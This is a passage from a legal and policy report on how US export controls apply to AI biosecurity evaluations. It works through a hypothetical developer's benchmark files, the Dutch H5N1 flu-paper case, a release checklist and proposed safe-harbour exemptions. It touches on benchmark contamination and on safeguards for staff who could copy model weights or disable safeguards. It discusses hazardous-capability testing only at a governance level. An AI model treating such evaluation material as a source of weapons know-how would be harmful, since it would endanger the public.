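| Key with an unpublished remedy peculiar to a Commerce-listed pathogen | Leaves the EAR on publication | Does not apply |
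| Key or transcript with unpublished technical data on a Munitions List agent | Does not apply | Needs approval first, on DDTC's view |
| Transcript that nobody has reviewed | Unknown | Unknown |

Benchmark questions have the strongest constitutional position as well as the strongest regulatory one. People write them for other people to read, and they contain no instructions for a machine to execute. The software that runs the test is closer to Junger's encryption code.

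An answer key is also written for human readers, but it can contain exact instructions, and the government would argue that it regulates those instructions because of what they do. The comparison with gun files is strongest when a machine can use the file directly. For example, a genetic sequence that a laboratory could order from a supplier is more like a file for a 3D-printed pistol than a paragraph of advice is.

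A raw transcript has the weakest claim to First Amendment protection, because it is unclear whose speech it is. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with a language model, as an extension of their own speech, but probably does not give the model rights of its own. They think the best argument for protecting model output may be the reader's right to receive information. Ostrander would have a stronger claim for excerpts that Pruitt chose as evidence in a report than for 350 raw files.

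None of this gives Ostrander permission to publish. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning suggests that a court would probably keep a weapons protocol offline until the case ended, and a company that published first would risk strict civil liability while it argued its constitutional case. To publish technical data lawfully, Ostrander would need written approval under section 120.34. Pruitt would have to ask DDTC which agency is "cognizant" of a privately funded transcript, since the answer is not obvious. She should also expect a refusal for anything that resembles a working method.

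Only three of Ostrander's 200 questions are on *Hold*. BIS rules would allow Ostrander to publish the other 197 now, with their answer keys. These include the 24 marked *EAR-listed*, which a biosecurity reviewer would most want to withhold, so legal clearance is a poor guide to what Ostrander should release.

### The Dutch flu paper

The nearest precedent for hazardous research findings comes from European law. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. It submitted a paper to the American journal *Science*. A US advisory board recommended leaving out the methods, then changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing a revised version.

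The Dutch government held that sending the manuscript to an American journal was an export of controlled technology. The virus was on the European Union's list of goods and technology with both civilian and weapons uses, and Regulation 428/2009 required a licence to export the know-how. Fouchier objected but applied for the licence. The government granted it on 27 April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June.

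Erasmus then challenged the requirement in court, arguing that the regulation's exclusions for basic scientific research and information in the public domain applied. A district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments in September 2013. It found that the work had a practical aim, whereas the regulation defined basic research as work not primarily directed at one. On the public-domain exclusion, it found that each method was known, but the group had made choices and reached a result that nobody had published. The court also read the exclusions narrowly because the regulation exists to prevent the spread of weapons.

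In July 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal set this ruling aside without deciding whether a scientist needs a licence to publish. The court held that Erasmus no longer had a legal interest in the answer because it had received its licence. The 2013 reasoning therefore has no formal force.

The Fouchier ruling is still the closest a court has come to the problem of Tran's assembled procedure, and the court ruled against the scientists. US rules are more permissive on two points. The EAR expressly treat a manuscript submitted to a journal as published, and they do not exclude research with a practical aim from fundamental research. If Fouchier had worked in Ohio, been free to publish, and used only unclassified technology on the Commerce list, he would not have needed a BIS licence to send the paper abroad. ITAR might have been a problem, because altered strains of some viruses can be classed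 as munitions.

The case matters to Ostrander because of Calderbrook. Britain kept its own version of the same European regulation when it left the European Union. If Bevan writes an answer about a listed pathogen in Bristol and emails it to San Francisco for publication, he may be exporting it from the United Kingdom, and the EAR's manuscript provision would not exempt him from British controls. Calderbrook should ask the British licensing authority before it sends such an answer. The Dutch licence came within weeks, but after months of public argument involving ministers, and an ordinary contractor can't count on that speed.

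### How benchmark makers have handled release

The best-known public benchmark on weapons knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan, Gopal et al., 2024) describes 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. To avoid publishing dangerous facts, the team asked about prerequisite or related knowledge, reasoning that a model that knows this probably knows the dangerous facts too. The team filtered out sensitive questions before release and kept a small group of especially sensitive ones private. It stated that the benchmark complied with US export controls, naming ITAR and the EAR.

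WMDP shows that a team can clear a large benchmark for release by designing it for publication from the start, although the claim that it complies with export controls is the team's own. A proxy benchmark like this measures hazardous ability only indirectly, and developers may accidentally train on its questions once they are public. These limitations were tolerable in 2024 for a test of textbook-level knowledge, but such a test is less useful for models that can troubleshoot an experiment.

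Götting, Medeiros, Sanders and colleagues (2025) published the method, scores and some examples from their *Virology Capabilities Test*, but did not publicly release the full question set. The test's 322 questions, many with images, cover laboratory problems that virologists meet in practice. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent.

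Withholding a benchmark protects better against attackers and accidental training on its contents, but its owner may lose the fundamental research exclusion and has to check each foreign recipient.

A benchmark could be kept private and still be used to test other developers' models. Bloomfield and colleagues, in their proposal for controlling pathogen data, describe "trusted research environments", secure computer systems to which approved researchers bring their code. The data stay inside, and only checked outputs may leave. They designed the scheme for data used to train AI models, but a benchmark could work in a similar way. A developer would submit its model, the host would run the questions and grade the answers, and the developer would receive a score, which is outside both ITAR and the EAR.

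If a benchmark's host sends the questions to a model running on a foreign developer's servers, the questions leave the country and the developer may keep them in its logs, even though the answer key stays in the United States. Running a copy of the model inside the host's secure system avoids this, but few developers will hand over the weights of an unreleased model. Alternatively, the host could send foreign developers only the questions that need no licence and keep the rest for tests inside the United States.

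Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest planting convincing but false records so that any use of them reveals a leak. A benchmark owner could add a few invented questions for the same purpose, as long as nobody counts them in the score.

### A release checklist

Pruitt should go through these steps for the exact files that Ostrander will post.

1. Freeze the package. It includes captions, appendices, hidden spreadsheet tabs, comments in the code and the repository's history, where a deleted answer may still be readable.
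2. Check the marks. Every file needs a final one, and nothing on *Hold* goes out.
3. Take out anything that might be Restricted Data or otherwise classified. The agency responsible has to decide on it, wherever the team found the information.
4. Leave out every *ITAR* passage unless a competent agency has approved that text for public release in writing. For a passage on a Munitions List subject marked *Outside* because it is public, confirm that the source is in a library, journal or patent, since a web page alone may not be enough.
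5. For *EAR99* and *EAR-listed* material, confirm that anyone may download it and pass it on, and that the host neither approves users one by one nor forbids reposting.
6. Get written consent from everyone with rights in the material, including Calderbrook, outside question writers, sponsors and any company whose model produced a transcript.
7. Ask Calderbrook whether British controls apply to the parts its staff wrote, before they send them.
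8. Read the package beside what Ostrander has already published, in case the two together reveal an answer.
9. Have a biosecurity specialist who did not write the questions judge whether the release is too dangerous even though it is lawful. That person should be able to stop it.
10. List what Ostrander is holding back, with the reason and the date of the decision. From that date, staff should treat the withheld items as unpublished and check who may still see them.
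11. Keep drafts inside the access lists until publication, unless they are going to genuine co-authors, journal reviewers or conference organisers. That exception works only under the EAR.
12. Recheck sections 734.7 and 120.34 in the week of release, and record the edition used, the names of the export and biosecurity reviewers, and the time and place of posting.
13. Name someone who can take the package down at any hour. Removal limits further copying but does not undo the release, so if a controlled passage has gone out by mistake, that person should also start the disclosure process the same day.

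## Proposals for an exemption covering AI safety tests

Neither ITAR nor the EAR has an exemption for testing whether an AI model is dangerous. That is why Ostrander divides its folders, keeps Paulo Freitas away from 123 of its 567 files, and applies for licences that will probably arrive after it releases the model. In late 2025 OpenAI and a group of lawyers separately asked the US government to change this.

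### The complaint and its evidence

In a December 2025 article, the lawyers, Bloomfield and colleagues, object mainly to timing. They estimate that a first authorisation takes a month or more, while a test takes a matter of weeks. The agencies' own average processing times support the first estimate. One test can also need several authorisations from two agencies with different criteria, and if the test exposes a weak safeguard, the team may have to share controlled information again to fix that safeguard.

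Multi-year licences weaken this complaint for a company that uses the same people every time, but they help less when a company brings in new specialists. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published after the Anthropic dispute of June 2026, each deemed-export application covers one foreign person and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the person might pass the information on.

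Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made the company's request in a letter to the White House science office on 27 October. Most of its 11 pages concern electricity, manufacturing and other policy. Only one bullet point covers export controls, and in it he calls the licence process "lengthy" without saying how long it takes.

Both documents describe a risk, but neither identifies a test that a licence delayed or that a company narrowed to avoid needing a licence. Bloomfield and colleagues treat OpenAI's letter as a sign that the problem is real, but a company that wants lighter rules has an interest in saying so. Still, the lack of published cases doesn't show that there are none, because a developer has little reason to announce that it cut a safety test short, and even less to announce that it broke the law.

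There is better evidence that legal worries in general narrow testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that researchers often test models on harmless stand-ins, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria, partly because a study of real weapons work might break national security laws or the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. That passage does not mention export controls, and it also cites the danger of spreading harmful information. An exemption for sharing files with foreign colleagues would not remove the treaties or that danger.

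Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that competitors in countries without these legal hurdles can move faster. The warning seems to apply more to China than to Europe, because Britain and the European Union control much of the same information. The Dutch government, for example, required an export licence for a flu paper.

### Guidance first, then a safe harbour

Bloomfield and colleagues want the agencies to act in two steps. The first is written guidance for genuine biosecurity evaluations, in which BIS and DDTC would:

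- confirm that such tests serve US national security
- explain which licences and other permissions suit them, including long-term ones
- set up faster review, with guaranteed response times
- confirm that running a test needs no licence under the EAR's ban on US persons supporting weapons programmes

The last item would probably do the most good for the least effort, because BIS could settle in one paragraph a question that now makes researchers worry about prison. The guaranteed deadline is harder, because BIS already often seems to miss its 90-day legal limit. A deadline works best when missing it has a consequence, such as automatic approval, and the agencies are unlikely to accept that for weapons information.

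Agencies can issue guidance quickly, but they can also easily depart from it. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic appeared to depart from BIS's cloud-computing opinions without withdrawing them. A company that asks for guidance might also learn that more of its transcripts need a licence than it had assumed. SIPRI has called for guidance on when AI models and training data meet the tests for controlled technology, and in the same list of suggestions it raises the possibility of new controls on sensitive AI systems.

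The second step is a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects people who meet its conditions. BIS would create a licence exception and DDTC a matching ITAR exemption, so that approved organisations could test models with foreign specialists without applying each time. Both would also cover work on safeguards after a test. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest five possible conditions:

1. The foreign specialists come from listed low-risk countries.
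2. The organisation has a biosecurity protocol.
3. It screens its staff.
4. It keeps records of its tests for the government to review.
5. It undergoes periodic audits.

Proponents of an exemption want similar relief for chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, which teams usually run at the same time. BIS and DDTC could not provide all of it, because the Energy Department controls Restricted Data and assistance to foreign nuclear programmes.

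Lehane made a broader request, asking BIS and DDTC either to issue general authorisations for exports and deemed exports related to AI safety work or to confirm that companies don't need them. The request covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear "and other sensitive domains", which could include hacking. Its only stated limit on people is that companies would work with "vetted personnel". He did not mention nationality, records or audits.

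In the next bullet point, Lehane asked the Justice Department to give companies immunity for testing whether models produce child abuse material. The conditions he offered were strict containment and protocols that the department's specialists or a similar body had approved in advance. Those conditions would suit weapons-related tests of models at least as well.

The two requests would have quite different effects on Ostrander. The table shows how many of the 567 files each person could read, assuming the lawyers' low-risk countries are the members of the Australia Group, each agency keeps its present way of counting nationalities, and OpenAI's version has no nationality limit.

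| Person | Now, without a licence | Under the lawyers' exemption | Under OpenAI's authorisation, after vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gareth Bevan (British) | 534 | 567 | 567 |
| Mehdi Karimi (Canadian and Iranian) | 534 | 539 | 567 |
| Paulo Freitas (Brazilian) | 444 | 444 | 567 |

The exemption would help Bevan mainly with the 23 files on *Hold*. If both regimes exempted the transfer, he could read a file before Joan Pruitt finished classifying it, which would save more time than a faster licence. Karimi would gain only the five files on the two excepted toxins, because his Iranian citizenship would still count under ITAR. Freitas would gain nothing. The EAR already let most listed biology go to Australia Group countries without a licence, so an EAR exception limited to those countries would add very little. Most of the value of the lawyers' proposal is therefore in its ITAR half.

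That half is also the hardest to get. The Arms Export Control Act requires the exemptions for Australia and the United Kingdom to exclude biological agents. DDTC could argue that an exemption for one activity, open only to approved organisations, is different from an exemption for a country. That argument may be right, but the department might want Congress to settle the point before allowing instructions for a munitions-grade agent to leave the country without a licence. Bloomfield and colleagues do not discuss this obstacle in their article.

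### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that an exemption could spread the most dangerous evaluation material. When a licence is required, an official considers the recipient before the transfer, whereas an audit happens afterwards. By then the file may have been abroad for a year, and the US government would find it hard to get back.

One reply is to base the exemption on how hazardous the material is. In their proposal on pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues restrict only a narrow upper range, and an exemption could likewise exclude complete procedures for Munitions List agents. But companies most need an exemption for these files, since Bevan can already read nearly everything else. A compromise would let approved foreign specialists read them inside a secure computer system but forbid copies. A specialist could still remember a step, though probably not the contents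 of 350 transcripts.

Even supporters of hiring foreign talent accept some exclusions. Just Security notes that ITAR has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals, and that a laboratory cannot always know in advance which regime a model's answer will fall under. It concludes that laboratories may have to exclude some employees from tests meant to elicit weapons information, while letting them use the model for other work.

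The second difficulty is vetting. A company can check a passport and a sanctions list, but it has no intelligence service to tell it whom an employee meets abroad. State law can also make vetting harder. A California employer that hires a firm to investigate someone must disclose the inquiry, get written consent and offer the person a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because nobody should share a counterintelligence assessment with a job candidate.

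The government could do the sensitive part of the vetting itself, keeping its evidence and giving the company only a recommendation. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued about a week before the June letter to Anthropic, directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies that may include help with vetting staff. Just Security proposes matching the depth of the check to the job. Most employees would need only a check of their status and of government lists, people who run weapons tests would also need a review of their foreign contacts, and the few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would need something closer to a security clearance.

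This arrangement is sensible for employees but harder to apply to an outside firm such as Calderbrook. The American government would have to vet people in Bristol or rely on British vetting. Someone would also have to decide which organisations are genuine evaluators, since a firm that wanted weapons information could describe itself as one. Neither proposal names the body that would decide. Lehane elsewhere asks the White House to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the government's single "front door" for AI companies, so it is an obvious candidate.

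Bloomfield and colleagues raise the third objection themselves. A developer that fears liability for what its model tells foreign users has a reason to test the model thoroughly before release. An exemption that covered everything done in the name of AI safety might weaken that reason.

The proposed exemption would cover the test but leave the developer responsible for what the released model tells the public. Testing would become easier, while the legal consequences of releasing a dangerous model would stay the same. This works only if the agencies regulate testing and release separately. Khawam and Schnabel, in Just Security, also want regulators to relax their expectations for less sensitive model outputs, because no filter stops everything. There are good reasons for each change, but making both would remove some of the pressure on developers to test. The government could compensate by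 offering the relaxed standard only to developers that had tested their models on the controlled subjects and kept the records.

### Existing exemptions for useful work

Both agencies have created exceptions for useful work before. The closest precedent in purpose is the EAR's carve-out for vulnerability disclosure. It is workable because a company can check who is responsible for fixing a program, and a patch makes the information less dangerous. Grading a model's answers fits this pattern poorly because it fixes nothing, whereas sending a dangerous answer to the engineer who will train the model to refuse it fits much better. If the agencies wanted to start small, an exemption for work on safeguards would be easier to defend than one for all testing.

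BIS wrote its rule on standards-setting in response to a problem like the one evaluators describe. In May 2019 it put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that cannot receive US items without a licence. Huawei's engineers sit on the committees that write technical standards, and some American companies held back from meetings because a comment might count as an unlicensed export. In June 2020 BIS allowed companies to release certain technology to Huawei for standards work without a licence. It extended this permission to other listed organisations in September 2022 and amended the rule again in 2024.

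The 2022 version was workable because it covered only technology under the lightest controls, along with some encryption technology, and required participants to intend to publish the resulting standard. A weapons test fits neither limit, because its most useful answers may be under the strictest controls and nobody should publish them. The rule is therefore a good precedent for BIS acting when legal uncertainty drives Americans out of valuable work, but a poor model for what an exemption should contain.

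ITAR section 126.18 is more useful as a model for vetting. It lets certain foreign companies share technical data with employees of other nationalities, provided that the host government has cleared the employee or the company screens for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, continuing ties to their agents or nationals, and business interests. Employers can ask about this conduct, and auditors can check it. In Karimi's case, the screening would focus on his present dealings with Iran and give less weight to a passport he acquired at birth.

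The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has since repealed, based an exemption on a person's employer instead. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule's controls on model weights did not apply to deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in a top tier of countries that included Australia and Canada. Payroll records would have been enough to decide most cases, but the wording would have excluded independent contractors.

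DDTC has been willing to add a narrow exemption when a control affects civilian work. In August 2025 it confirmed controls on large underwater drones, which oil companies and oceanographers use, and added an exemption for certain services involving them, according to K&L Gates' *ITAR Final Rule Revises The USML And Adds New License Exemption* (2025). The final rule came seven months after the interim one. AI developers can expect to wait at least that long, since neither DDTC nor BIS has proposed a rule for their tests.

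### What the agencies have done

BIS and DDTC do not appear to have publicly answered either request by December 2026. Just Security was still calling for a published framework on foreign employees' access after the Anthropic controls ended on 30 June. It also cites a report in The Information that officials had considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but industry opposition kept the idea out of the June executive order. Some officials were apparently considering stricter rules for these employees while the companies were asking for looser ones.

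Legal 500 lists no exemption for AI tests among DDTC's proposed ITAR changes of 1 October 2026, which include a new exemption for sending foreign-made defense articles back for repair. One of the changes could help a little. According to Mondaq's *Department Of State Proposes Targeted ITAR And USML Decontrols* (2026), DDTC would exclude from control unclassified descriptions of what an item does, if they do not explain how, and descriptions of performance that give no specifications. Pruitt could then write her findings about military subjects with more confidence, but the change would not affect an answer key that explains a method.

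BIS's November rule on advanced chips shows that the agency still favours approving organisations in advance. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes an exception for chips going to preapproved entities in the United Arab Emirates and easier treatment for approved chip designers. The same rule removed two licence exceptions and an authorisation for approved data centres, all from the Biden administration, so a company that builds its testing programme around an exemption should plan for losing it.

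The exemption in Commerce's second letter to Anthropic is the closest thing to the permission that OpenAI requested, and Commerce issued it far faster than it could have completed a rulemaking. But the exemption lifted a requirement that Commerce had just imposed on one company's model, and it could not change ITAR.

The government may also have given permission privately. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the June episode appeared in the Federal Register, and agencies do not normally publish individual licences. A developer could therefore hold a broad authorisation for its tests without its competitors knowing. Ostrander can ask BIS and DDTC what they have approved for similar work, and should check their guidance pages as well as the Federal Register, because agencies can post new FAQ answers without making a rule.
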